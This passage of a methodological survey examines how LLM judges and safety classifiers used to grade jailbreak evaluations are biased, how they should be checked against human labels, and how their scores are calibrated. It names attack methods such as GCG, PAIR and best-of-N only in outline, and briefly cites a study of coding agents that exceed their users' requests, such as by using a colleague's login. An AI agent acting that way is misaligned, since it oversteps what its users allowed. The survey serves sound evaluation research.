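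The size of this judge's error depends on the quality of the model being evaluated. If 92.5% of a model's comments are valid, the judge would approve 94.4%, which is close to the truth. If only half are valid, it would still approve 85.5%. The estimate would therefore be far too high for a new model that is much worse than the earlier ones.

Jain and colleagues studied only code feedback. If a judge behaves the same way when asked "Is this answer safe?", it will miss harmful answers and make attack success rates too low. The weaker judges in Gao's comparison did miss most harmful answers, but Haiku's strictness about financial advice shows that not all judges tend to approve. A simple test for this tendency is to reverse the question. A judge that calls a comment valid should answer "no" when asked whether the comment contains an error, and a judge that says "yes" to both questions is agreeing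 with the wording. Some judges catch more invalid comments but recognise fewer valid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of invalid comments (53.5%) but recognised the smallest share of valid ones (83.8%).

### Outputs from the grader's own model

In many evaluations, the judge has to grade answers from its own model or a close relative. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a study of language bias in judges, cites earlier work suggesting that judges favour text with low perplexity, meaning text that the judge model finds easy to predict. A model's own answers are usually easy for it to predict, so a judge may favour them. Related models may benefit too. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes how a model trained on another model's outputs can pick up its style and then receive better marks from that model or its relatives.

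The bias is hard to measure because a strong model that picks its own answer may be right. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to remove this difficulty by comparing answers of equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 everyday questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each answer out of ten, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the twenty models then chose between its own answer and an equal one, once in each order. Yang and colleagues counted a choice only if the model made it both times:

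bias = share of pairs in which the model chose its own answer twice − share of other models' pairs in which it chose a designated answer twice.

Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer twice in 74.1% of pairs and the designated answer in 43.4%, which gives a bias of +31 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked its own answers down, with a bias of −23 points. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three had a bias close to zero. An evaluator therefore can't assume that every judge favours itself and subtract a standard amount.

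The subtraction does not seem able to remove general preferences for a style or length, although Yang and colleagues write that it does. In the baseline pairs, the designated answer is as likely to be the shorter one as the longer one. A model that rates long answers higher and also writes them would therefore get a high bias score even if it had no preference for its own work as such. The claim of equal quality is also approximate, since the two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the permitted gap. In a check on deliberately close cases, the method agreed with three experts 79.8% of the time on whether two answers were equally good. The breakdown by type of task is unusable because two tables give different figures for the same models. For example, one lists Gemma-3-27B at −0.12 on text generation and the other lists it at +0.12.

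The result matters to an evaluator whichever explanation is right, because the judge's own model still gains or loses. A team can test its judge by having an unrelated model reword the answers from the judge's family, checking that the meaning is unchanged, and repeating the comparisons. A large change in the win rate would suggest that the judge was responding to style. Using a judge unrelated to any of the models under test avoids the most direct form of the bias. If no such judge is available, a team can have the judge pick the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then take the majority, as Yang and colleagues did. Their method reduced large biases by 31.5% on average, so most of the bias remained.

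### The order of two answers

In pairwise grading, the order of the answers can decide the verdict. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that swapping the order moved win rates by up to 29 percentage points, more than any of the surface features they tested. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest shift and favoured the second answer, while Llama 3 70B favoured the first by 18 points. Two of the eleven judges shifted by 1 point or less.

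The baseline in the study by Yang and colleagues also shows the effect of answer order. Because the designated answer is arbitrary, a judge that always kept its choice when the order changed would pick that answer twice in about half of the pairs. Doubling the baseline therefore gives the approximate share of pairs in which the judge chose the same answer in both orders. That share was about 84% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and just over 1% for Llama-3.2-3B. The small model's self-preference score was close to zero only because it almost never chose the same answer twice. These pairs were close in quality, so order could affect the choice more than it would in pairs with an obvious winner.

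If one model's answers always come first, position bias helps or hurts that model. Randomising the order removes this systematic effect but makes every verdict that depended on position random. Suppose a model deserves to win 70% of comparisons, and position decides 30% of verdicts regardless of content. With random order, its measured win rate would be 64%. It is better to grade each pair in both orders, record a tie when the verdict flips, and publish the share that flipped, although this doubles the number of gradings. Pointwise grading avoids the problem because the judge sees only one answer at a time.

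### Language and type of harm

Translation should not change whether an answer is safe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used Google Translate to put answers into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi, then compared each judge's verdicts across these languages and English. They treated each language as a rater and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but works for more than two raters. On requests about violence, crime and similar subjects, four of the six judges had an alpha of 0.75 or more for whether the response was safe. On requests about automated decisions and regulated advice, the highest alpha of any judge was 0.58.

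Raw agreement made the judges look much more consistent than alpha did. Command-A's safety verdicts on the advice matched across languages 98.7% of the time, but its alpha was 0.09 because it gave nearly every answer the same verdict, and the few exceptions in one language seldom recurred in another. GPT-4o mini, which had written all the answers, gave the same verdict to every piece of advice in all six languages. Alpha can't be calculated when the verdicts never vary, and perfect agreement of this kind doesn't show whether the judge could recognise bad advice.

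Accuracy also varies with the type of harm. In the experiments by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, every judge agreed with the human majority less than 60% of the time on self-harm, while the best judge reached 78% on child sexual abuse material. A single accuracy figure for the whole test set would hide this gap.

The direction of the language error is less clear. *Fairness or Fluency?* cites several studies in which pointwise judges gave lower scores to text in languages with little training data. If the score measures safety, a model that is equally safe in every language will look less safe in the languages with little training data. Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured only consistency, so their figures do not show whether translation made the judges stricter or more lenient. Any study that compares attack success rates in English and Hausa, as Said and Sani did, needs the judge's error rates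 for each language.

A paired test of translations needs a fluent speaker, because machine translation can add or remove harmful content. It also needs enough pairs in each language. If a team divides 200 pairs among five languages, each gets 40, and even if no verdicts change in those 40 pairs, the true rate of change could still be about 7%.

### Changes that should alter the verdict

A grader that passes every output would get a perfect score on all the pointwise tests above. The team therefore needs a second set of pairs in which the change *should* reverse the verdict, and it counts the verdicts that stay the same. It could remove the harmful step from an answer, or keep the answer and change the rubric's definition of harm. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 general judges and specialised safety graders in a similar way. The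 graders could learn from new information in the prompt, but they were generally unlikely to change their evaluations when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with what they had already learned. A judge like this may ignore the most carefully written part of a new rubric.

The second set should include answers that sound harmful but are useless. A model may get an essential step wrong through ignorance, or because its training has led it to give a convincing fake instead of a refusal. The answer still has the tone, structure and vocabulary of real help, like the bread recipe with the oven at 50°C. If the rubric tests for useful content, a flag on such an answer is a false positive that inflates the attack success rate.

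To test whether a grader accepts instructions because they look right, a team can start with harmless material it can verify, such as recipes or repair instructions. It makes two versions of each answer, one correct and one with a single essential value wrong, and asks the grader whether the instructions would work. A grader that accepts a recipe with the oven wrongly set to 50°C is recognising only the form of a recipe. A grader that rejects it may still miss a mistake in specialist chemistry, so experts would have to prepare a small set of pairs for each field where the result matters. Good results on these tests also don't guarantee that a grader will withstand text written deliberately to mislead it.

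### Why agreement with people is not enough

A grader can agree with people for the wrong reason. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant describe a test set in which 80% of the safe answers contain an apology. A hypothetical set with the same rate might have apologies in 400 of 500 safe answers and 50 of 500 harmful ones. A grader that passes every answer with an apology and flags all the others would be right about 400 of the safe answers and 450 of the harmful ones. It would reach 85% accuracy and a kappa of 0.70 without assessing harm. On a new set where half of the answers in each group contain an apology, its accuracy would be 50%.

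Real graders show a milder version of this gap. On the original answers used by Eiras and colleagues, WildGuard was 93% accurate and Llama Guard 92%, so a team choosing between them by agreement with people would have seen no meaningful difference. When the answers were rewritten as stories, WildGuard missed more of the harmful ones than before, but Llama Guard did not. In the experiments at Cohere, the larger judges agreed with people more often than the smaller ones did, but the irrelevant changes did not consistently affect them less.

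*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) makes a similar point about human preferences. One of its four judges, Skywork, lacked the length bias that the other three had, a difference that a single accuracy figure can hide.

Before making any new pairs, a team that already has human labels can use them to check whether a grader relies on a shortcut. In the invented set of 1,000 answers, the team would separate out the 100 safe answers without an apology and the 50 harmful answers with one. The grader that relies on apologies gets all 150 wrong.

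## Checking a grader against human labels

Published accuracies for the same HarmBench safety classifier range from 45% to 90%, and much of the gap probably comes from which outputs the researchers gave people to label. An agreement figure also depends on how many outputs people labelled, how often the labellers agreed with each other, and which measure the researchers calculated.

### Drawing the sample and labelling it

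The labelled outputs should come from the evaluation itself, with the same models, attacks, languages and defences. An evaluation with four models and five attacks has 20 combinations of model and attack. If a team draws at random from all the outputs, an attack that makes thousands of attempts will fill most of the sample. It's better to draw a fixed number from each combination and record how many outputs that combination contained.

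Each sample should include both outputs that the grader flagged and outputs that it passed. Labeling flagged outputs measures the grader's precision, but a team can find missed harm only by labeling passed outputs. Where harm is rare, a random sample contains few flagged outputs, so many teams add extra ones. This skews the raw percentages, and the team has to correct for it afterwards.

The check in *FinSafetyBench* (2026), a benchmark of harmful financial requests, shows how much the mix of flagged and passed outputs in a sample can affect the measured error rates. Three people with graduate training in finance labelled 100 examples for each attack method, about half flagged by the judge, Qwen3-32B, and half passed. The published sensitivity is 91.5% and the false positive rate is 4.2%, which is consistent with counting directly from that evenly split sample. The left column below reconstructs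 the sample per 1,000 labels. The right column applies the same labels to a hypothetical collection in which the judge flagged only one output in ten.

| | Labelled sample (1,000) | Whole collection (10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, harmful | 480 | 960 |
| Flagged, harmless | 20 | 40 |
| Passed, harmful | 45 | 810 |
| Passed, harmless | 455 | 8,190 |
| Precision | 96% | 96% |
| Sensitivity | 91% | 54% |
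| False positive rate | 4.2% | 0.5% |

In both columns, 9% of the passed outputs are harmful. The collection has nine passed outputs for every flagged one, so missed outputs make up a larger share of the harmful ones, and sensitivity falls to 54%. The judge's labels would give a harm rate of 10% when the true rate was 17.7%. *FinSafetyBench* concludes that its automated success rates may be slightly too low, which is right if the judge flagged about half of all outputs but greatly understates the problem if it flagged a tenth. A team can calculate the right-hand column by weighting each label by the number of outputs it represents.

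Labellers should see the same material as the grader, but not its verdict, which could sway them. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested whether AI coding agents go beyond what their users asked for, using three judges that each checked for one behaviour, such as using a colleague's login. The labeller did not know the judges' verdicts or which model had produced each transcript. For one judge, the labeller also did not know whether the agent had received an explicit rule against the behaviour. The labeller could answer "can't tell" and gave a written reason for each label. For each judge, Lim and Neo sampled four flagged transcripts, three passed ones and three borderline ones, then weighted the results to estimate precision and sensitivity on the full set.

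If at least two people label each output independently, a team can measure how far the task itself is open to dispute, which it can't do with only one labeller. Before labelling starts, the team should write down how it will settle disagreements, for example by taking the majority of three labels. It should calculate the published accuracy on labels it didn't use to revise the rubric or choose between graders. The grader that scores best on a set of 100 labels has usually been helped by luck, so its accuracy on that set is likely to be too high.

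The results should appear as a full table of counts for every model, attack and topic compared, along with the number of cases left out. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) stopped recorded AI agents at a risky moment and asked models for the next step. Five judges then rated how far each model's reasoning had recognised the risk. The judges matched the human label on 45 of the 66 samples (68.2%) that had both an agreed human label and a clear winner among the judges. Those 45 matches are 55% of the full set of 82 samples.

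### How many labels are enough

In Lim and Neo's study, one judge agreed with the labeller on 7 of 10 transcripts. The 95% confidence interval, using Wilson's formula for small samples, runs from about 40% to 89%, so the judge could be good or could be worse than a coin toss on an even mix of cases. Another judge agreed on all 10, but its interval still extends down to 72%. Lim and Neo accept this limit and write that they meant to detect substantial errors, not to set a tight bound on the error rate.

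The interval narrows slowly. These are the values for a grader that agrees with people on 90% of the labelled outputs:

| Outputs labelled | 95% interval for true agreement |
|---|---|
| 10 | 60% to 98% |
| 50 | 79% to 96% |
| 100 | 83% to 94% |
| 400 | 87% to 93% |
| 1,000 | 88% to 92% |

Sensitivity and specificity each use only part of the sample, so their intervals are wider. In *Scenes as an Attack Surface* (2026), a study of attacks on models that read images, three people labelled 50 responses from one model. The majority called 78% of them successful attacks, the judge (GPT-4o-mini) called 72% successful, and the two agreed on 94%. These figures imply that the judge flagged 36 of the 39 responses the majority called successful, missed 3, and correctly passed all 11 of the others.

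The grader raised no false alarms, but only 11 responses could have produced one, so the true false positive rate could be as high as 26%. On a model that resists nearly every attack, a rate like that would make up most of the measured attack success rate. The sample was random, which is appropriate for measuring overall agreement, but the model it came from failed so often that the sample included too few harmless responses to estimate the false positive rate well.

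A team can choose its sample size by deciding how precisely it needs to know the grader's error rates. To learn whether a false positive rate is nearer 7% or 13%, it needs about 400 outputs that people consider harmless. It needs a separate set of this size for each model or attack whose rates it wants to compare. If the team later uses these error rates to correct a success rate, the corrected rate will also carry their uncertainty.

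### When people disagree

Human labels also contain errors, and a grader can't be shown to be accurate on a question that people answer inconsistently. The labellers recruited by Shang and colleagues agreed with each other 88.9% of the time on whether an agent's next step was safe, but only 63.8% of the time on how far the model's reasoning had recognised the risk, which they rated on a four-level scale. Shang and colleagues therefore treat the risk-recognition rating as a diagnostic aid and base their main results on the safety rating and the type of action the agent took.

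Agreement between people is a natural baseline for a grader, but it is easy to make the comparison unfair by accident. Suppose each labeller is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent. Two of them will agree on 82% of outputs. The majority of three is right 97.2% of the time, so a grader with the same 90% accuracy as each labeller will match the majority on 87.8%. The grader appears almost six points better than a person, even though the two are equally accurate. *Scenes as an Attack Surface* makes this kind of comparison when it compares its judge's 94% agreement with the majority to the 86% to 94% agreement between pairs of people. A fair comparison would use the grader's agreement with each person separately, or would compare its agreement with the majority to each person's agreement with the majority of the others.

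*Chain of Risk* (2026) compared judges with individual people. Two judges and three people scored the severity of harm in models' reasoning from 1 to 5. A judge and a person gave the same score 84.7% of the time, and two people did so 80.9% of the time. The sample had only 80 items, some of them final answers instead of reasoning, so a gap of about four percentage points means little. Even a larger gap would not prove that the judges were more accurate than people, because a mistake shared by all the judges and people, such as trusting a calm tone, raises every agreement figure.

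When a grader and a human label disagree, someone has to decide which is right. In Lim and Neo's study, a judge and the labeller disagreed on three transcripts. In each, the user had only asked a question, and the agent had edited comments or documentation while answering. The rubric counted any edit to a file, but the labeller had assumed that harmless edits didn't matter. Lim and Neo kept the judge's verdicts, which the wording of the rubric supports. However, a reader may understand "acting without being asked" as the labeller did. On that reading, the judge's weighted precision was only 55%, a figure based on at most seven flagged transcripts.

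If a team reviews only the cases where the grader and the human labeller disagree, any label it changes to match the grader raises agreement, and no correction can lower it. The team also misses cases where both made the same mistake. Rechecking a random sample of the agreed cases gives some protection.

A grader can also disagree with people because of the options it was given. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) used a judge to classify why models had refused harmful questions when they had documents to consult. The judge could choose safety, missing information or "other". People agreed with it about 85% of the time and with each other 92% of the time. In nearly all the disputes, the model had apologised for lacking documents and then given an informative answer anyway. People did not consider these responses refusals, but the judge had no option for them.

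### Why raw agreement misleads

*MHSafeEval* (2026) tested whether language models acting as counsellors harm the people they talk to. Two annotators, who did not know the judge's verdicts, each labelled about 90 usable samples. The judge agreed with annotator A on 86.8% of them, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.33. With annotator B, agreement was lower, at 80.0%, but kappa was higher, at 0.39. The published percentages are enough to reconstruct both tables:

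| | Annotator A | Annotator B |
|---|---|---|
| Both say harmful | 75 | 63 |
| Only the judge says harmful | 5 | 14 |
| Only the annotator says harmful | 7 | 4 |
| Both say harmless | 4 | 9 |
| Raw agreement | 86.8% | 80.0% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Sensitivity | 91% | 94% |
| Specificity | 44% | 39% |
| Youden's J | 0.36 | 0.33 |

Annotator A labeled only 9 samples harmless, and the judge flagged 5 of them as harmful. Harmless samples were so rare that these disagreements barely lowered raw agreement. Annotator B labeled 23 samples harmless, which lowered raw agreement and raised kappa but hardly changed Youden's J. The two annotators evidently used different thresholds for harm, which is not apparent from either agreement figure alone.

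Some researchers respond to lopsided labels by dropping kappa. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits it because its validation sets are deliberately skewed, and kappa can then be very low even when raw agreement is high, a paradox that Cicchetti and Feinstein documented in 1990. The paper uses PABAK and Gwet's AC1 instead. With two labels, PABAK fixes chance agreement at one half, which makes it twice the raw agreement minus one. AC1 uses an estimate of chance agreement that is low when nearly all labels are the same. For annotator A, PABAK would be 0.74 and AC1 0.84, even though the judge wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless samples. The four counts are more useful than any of these statistics, because kappa is hard to compare between samples and its replacements can hide such a failure completely.

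*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the largest study of the gap between raw agreement and kappa. It covers 21 judges from nine providers on three public test sets, with about 541,000 judgments in total. On MT-Bench, where judges predict which of two answers people preferred, every judge's raw agreement was about 34 to 41 points above its kappa. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, at 0.51, with 84.9% agreement.

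Norman and colleagues put the gap down to chance. MT-Bench has three possible labels (first answer, second answer, tie), so they take chance agreement to be about a third. But that can't be the whole explanation:

(0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.78,

and the judges with 85% agreement scored nearer 0.48. Ties probably account for the rest. Their raw agreement leaves out every pair that people called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. A kappa of 0.48 with one-third chance agreement implies raw agreement of about 65% on all pairs. That is almost exactly the 66% that Zheng and colleagues measured for GPT-4 with ties included. On this reading, about 20 points of the gap come from discarding the ties and about 17 from chance.

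A judge that gives the same verdict each time is not necessarily accurate. For example, a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. Norman and colleagues ran judges several times on the same pairs of answers. Qwen 3 8B had a repeatability of 0.99, one of the highest in the study, but it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same combination to a lesser degree.

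Their recommended checks include reporting kappa, swapping the order of answers, repeating each verdict at least three times and using two different test sets. These checks take little effort and are worth doing, but public test sets can't replace labels on the outputs being graded. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, where the labels are based on correctness rather than human preference.

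### The same grader on other models and topics

Distribution shift is a difference between the outputs a grader was checked on and the outputs it now grades. It can come from a new model with a different writing style, an attack that distorts the answers, or a topic where harm is harder to recognise. The shift changes the grader's error rates even though the grader itself stays the same.

*MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, compared Llama Guard's labels with human labels on outputs from five models. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

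| Model under attack | Agreement | Kappa | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 77% | 0.15 | 73% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79% | 0.12 | 76% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 79% | 0.34 | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 78% | 0.53 | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93% | 0.83 | 57% |

For the first four models, raw agreement is almost identical. For DeepSeek and Qwen3, though, Llama Guard's agreement with the human labels was only three or four points better than chance, compared with 25 points for Gemini. A check on Llama 3.1 8B alone would have made Llama Guard look reliable. Part of the spread in kappa comes from lopsided labels rather than worse grading, and these columns don't separate the two effects. But the choice of grader clearly mattered for the two weakest cases, where two other judges gave attack success rates about 30 points apart.

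Agreement between graders can also vary by topic. Indira Saravanan and Fraser ran three safety classifiers on the same responses and found similar overall flag rates of 14% for Llama Guard 3, 17% for ShieldGemma and 20% for WildGuard. On fraud, however, ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% and WildGuard 16%, while on chemical weapons, ShieldGemma flagged 33% and Llama Guard 16%. ShieldGemma's low rate on fraud is unsurprising because none of the four policies it checks covers fraud. Without human labels, nobody can tell which classifier was right about chemical weapons, but the choice of classifier would change which topics a study ranked as most dangerous.

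Agreement with human labels can vary widely even within one evaluation on a single subject. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) had LLM judges apply seven criteria to responses to users with signs of psychosis, such as whether the response endorsed a delusion. Average kappa with the human consensus was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. Kappa on individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00, so an overall kappa can hide low agreement on the criterion that matters most to a reader.

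### The study that compared graders to a coin flip

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is the most pessimistic check of safety graders, and one of the largest. Its researchers chose 100 harmful requests at random from HarmBench and put them to four open models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen3 32B. They used five methods:

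- direct prompting, which asks the plain question repeatedly;
- GCG, which adds a string of characters chosen to make the model start complying;
- GCG-REINFORCE, which also uses a grader's score to choose that string;
- PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request;
- best-of-N, which changes characters in the request at random, up to 10,000 times, and keeps the output that a grader considers most likely to be harmful.

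A fine-tuned version of the grader StrongREJECT scored every output, and people labelled only the outputs it flagged. The researchers labelled 2,370 outputs themselves and hired labellers for another 4,272. The hired labellers first had to pass a ten-question quiz. They used a scale from 1, a clear refusal, to 5, full compliance, and anything from 3 upwards counted as harmful. A program that would not run could still count as harmful if it was an attempt to fulfil the request. The researchers reviewed 90 labelling assignments and found 95% agreement on whether outputs were harmful.

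StrongREJECT had flagged all 6,642 labelled outputs, but people judged only 1,437 of them (about 22%) harmful and the other 5,205 harmless. The text of the paper reverses the percentages, giving 78% harmful and 22% harmless. It also says that the number of outputs fell steadily from level 1 to level 5, which fits the counts but not those percentages.

The study then tested four other graders (Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier) on 2,746 of the outputs, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for every pair of model and attack, so that guessing would give 50% accuracy. The graders' average accuracy was 57% according to the text and 53% according to one caption. On direct prompting, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of the time for the larger Gemma.

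Moving the cut-off did not help. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and JailJudge's AUC on Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE attacks to 0.64 for GCG attacks.

The researchers also corrected each attack's success rate by multiplying it by the grader's precision on that attack, which can reverse a ranking. In an invented example, an attack with a measured rate of 90% and a precision of 20% drops to 18%, while one with a rate of 50% and a precision of 60% drops only to 30%. In one of the published comparisons, Best-of-N was the most successful attack before the correction and the least successful after it. Best-of-N makes so many attempts that a grader has thousands of chances to raise a false alarm. Multiplying by precision removes false alarms but does not add back harmful outputs that the grader missed, so the correction can only lower a rate.

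### How much the selection explains

Safety graders performed barely better than chance on the outputs in this study, but the filter, StrongREJECT, had already removed the easy cases, the plain refusals. StrongREJECT flags outputs that look harmful to a learned grader, and the flagged outputs that people then rejected were mainly ones that only looked harmful. Other graders that respond to similar features would misclassify many of the same outputs.

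An example with invented numbers illustrates how far this can shift the result. Suppose an attack produces 10,000 outputs and StrongREJECT flags 1,000 of them, of which 220 are harmful. The other 9,000 are all harmless refusals. A second grader correctly labels 57% of the flagged outputs, with the same accuracy on harmful and harmless ones, and 99% of the refusals.

| Second grader | On the 1,000 flagged outputs | On all 10,000 outputs |
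|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57% | 95% |
| Sensitivity | 57% | 57% |
| False positive rate | 43% | 4.3% |
| Youden's J | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Precision | 27% | 23% |

Two researchers could correctly report accuracies of 57% and 95% for the same grader and the same attack. Even in the 95% case, the grader would flag 5.5% of outputs when only 2.2% were harmful, so the measured rate of harmful outputs would be 2.5 times the true rate.

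The conclusion of *A Coin Flip for Safety* is therefore narrower than its title suggests. Once one grader has flagged an output from an attack, the four other graders add little information about whether it is harmful. This matters because many studies count an attack as successful as soon as a grader flags any output. The study doesn't measure how these graders perform on all of a model's outputs. It also can't show how many harmful outputs StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the ones it passed.

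Selection affects other parts of the study too. Human-rated harmfulness did not rise as the attacks went on, which could mean that the attacks only get better at scoring well with graders. But the researchers note that filtering probably removed many early refusals, making the starting level look high. They also published a set of 41 requests on which the graders averaged 70% accuracy instead of 57%. They chose these requests based on the graders' accuracy on the same labels, so part of the improvement is luck and would probably disappear on new outputs.

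Some of the errors also arise because the human labels and Llama Guard define harmful differently. The human labels record whether the model complied, while Llama Guard looks for content on a list of hazards. Labellers would therefore mark a compliant answer with nothing dangerous in it as harmful, and Llama Guard would mark it as safe.

Gao found the HarmBench classifier 90.1% accurate on 596 answers, which allows a direct comparison with the later study. HarmBench's developers built that set to validate this classifier, and it also contains outputs from many attacks and models, so attacks alone don't reduce the classifier to guessing. But the later study used newer models and a StrongREJECT filter, and either could have lowered the accuracy. The filter was the same for every model and attack, so the 13-point difference between Llama and Gemma on direct prompting suggests some real distribution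 shift. But the filter may have let through harder cases from one model than from the other.

Studies that find 95% agreement or more tend to ask easier questions or use clearer cases. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found agreement of 95% to 96% on 100 responses, with a kappa of at least 0.90. Their judge had to decide whether each response contained the same information as a reference answer, not whether it was harmful, and the two researchers did the human labelling themselves. In *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026), GPT-4 matched the human majority on harmfulness for 96% of 100 responses. But the three labellers were almost unanimous (a kappa of 0.97), which the researchers took as a sign that the cases were well defined.

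A grader's agreement with human labels depends on the mix of easy and hard cases in the sample. Shang and colleagues deliberately included actions on which their five judges had split. The judges' most common verdict on safety matched the human label for 66 of 84 actions (78.6%), but for 97.4% of the actions on which all five agreed. Those percentages imply that the judges were unanimous on 38 or 39 actions and that their most common verdict matched the human label on only about 62% of the others. At these rates, the same judges would score about 94% on a sample where nine in ten cases were unanimous.

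A study with the budget of *A Coin Flip for Safety* could settle much of the uncertainty by labelling a small random sample of the outputs the grader passed. The researchers left these unlabelled because most would be obvious refusals and would use up the labelling budget. Labelling 300 of them would have taken less than 5% of the study's labels. If people had found no harmful outputs among the 300, the true share could still be as high as about 1%. In the invented collection above, StrongREJECT could then have missed up to 90 harmful outputs among the 9,000 it passed, compared with the 220 it caught.

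## Calibrating scores and setting the threshold

A grader's error rates depend on its threshold, the score at or above which an output counts as harmful. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful outputs but causes more false alarms. Researchers often leave it at 0.5, which makes sense only if the scores are accurate probabilities and both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

### What a score of 0.8 should mean

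A grader is calibrated if about 80% of the outputs it scores at 0.8 have the property it is checking for, and likewise for every other score. A safety classifier's score usually comes from the probabilities the model assigns to "safe" and "unsafe" as its next word, rescaled to add up to 1. That calculation doesn't ensure that the score matches how often people would call such outputs harmful.

To check calibration, a team draws a random sample of the outputs it plans to grade and has people label them without seeing the scores. It then compares each score with the share of outputs that people called harmful. Here is an invented grader that gives only five different scores:

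| Score | Outputs | Harmful | Share harmful | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 500 | 60 | 12% | 7 |
| 0.30 | 100 | 28 | 28% | 2 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 38 | 38% | 12 |
| 0.70 | 100 | 48 | 48% | 22 |
| 0.95 | 200 | 146 | 73% | 22 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each row weighted by its share of the outputs:

ECE = 0.5 × 7 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 12 + 0.1 × 22 + 0.2 × 22 = 11.5 points.

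This grader is overconfident at both ends. Scores of 0.95 and 0.05 both imply 95% confidence in the verdict, but only 73% of outputs scored 0.95 are harmful, and only 88% of those scored 0.05 are harmless. Many papers calculate ECE from this confidence instead of from the probability of harm, and ECE figures calculated in these two ways are not exactly comparable.

Real scores are continuous, so researchers sort them into ranges, often ten or fifteen, to compute ECE. Small samples inflate the result. If a range holds only ten outputs with a true rate of 80%, the observed share will typically be off by about 13 points, and ECE counts that difference as error whether the share is too high or too low.

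### Refitting the scores

A team can correct the scores with a curve fitted to the labels. Platt scaling uses a logistic curve with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

new score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a × logit(s) + b))), where logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s)).

For the grader above, the best fit has a ≈ 0.5 and b ≈ −0.5, which turns 0.95 into 0.73, 0.70 into 0.48 and 0.05 into 0.12. A reward model's scores have no fixed range, so the raw score replaces the logit. Temperature scaling is a simpler version that fits only a and keeps b at zero. It can correct overconfidence, but it never changes a score of 0.50, which should become 0.38 in this example.

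Isotonic regression fits a curve that never falls, without assuming any other shape. It replaces each score with the share of outputs at that score that were harmful, and merges neighbouring scores wherever the higher one has a lower share. The shares in the table already rise from row to row, so the new scores would be the values in the "share harmful" column.

That freedom is risky with few labels, because the curve can fit noise in the sample. *NEXUS* (2026), a safety system for AI agents that use tools, had only 60 cases for fitting. Its developers chose Platt scaling because they considered it more stable, and it cut ECE by a factor of about 6.5, to 1.3%. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that isotonic regression memorised the labels when a panel of judges produced few distinct scores.

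A refit can also shrink the differences between scores. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a panel of language models gave diagnoses lower scores than doctors did, and the researchers used 300 expert scores to fit isotonic curves. The new averages matched the experts' by construction, but the curves raised all the scores while the maximum stayed at 5, so the scores ended up closer together.

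Any refit looks good when tested on the labels used to fit it. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) avoids this problem by splitting the labelled answers into ten parts, fitting on nine and testing on the tenth, and repeating this so that each part is tested once. It chooses thresholds the same way.

### How well calibrated are safety classifiers?

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine safety classifiers. When the classifiers judged responses, their average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for a HarmBench classifier built on Llama 2. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with more than 90% confidence.

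Some of the classifiers were much worse calibrated on users' requests when those requests were disguised by jailbreak attacks. Llama Guard 3's ECE rose from 8.8% on plain HarmBench requests to 46.2% on disguised ones, and WildGuard's rose from 6.3% to 34.9%. WildGuard still recognised most of the disguised requests, with an F1 score of 92.8%, so a classifier can be accurate but badly calibrated.

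When the classifiers judged responses, as most safety evaluations require, attacks made little difference to calibration on average. The nine classifiers' mean ECE was about 20% on the attack set and 21% on the four regular sets. But ECE varied widely with the model that wrote the responses. Llama Guard 2 had an ECE of 6% on responses from Qwen and 39% on those from Zephyr. Some of that spread is due to chance, because each model supplied only 33 to 69 responses, which Liu and colleagues sorted into 15 ranges. All nine classifiers had an ECE of zero on GPT-4's responses, because the attacks had failed and the refusals were easy to classify.

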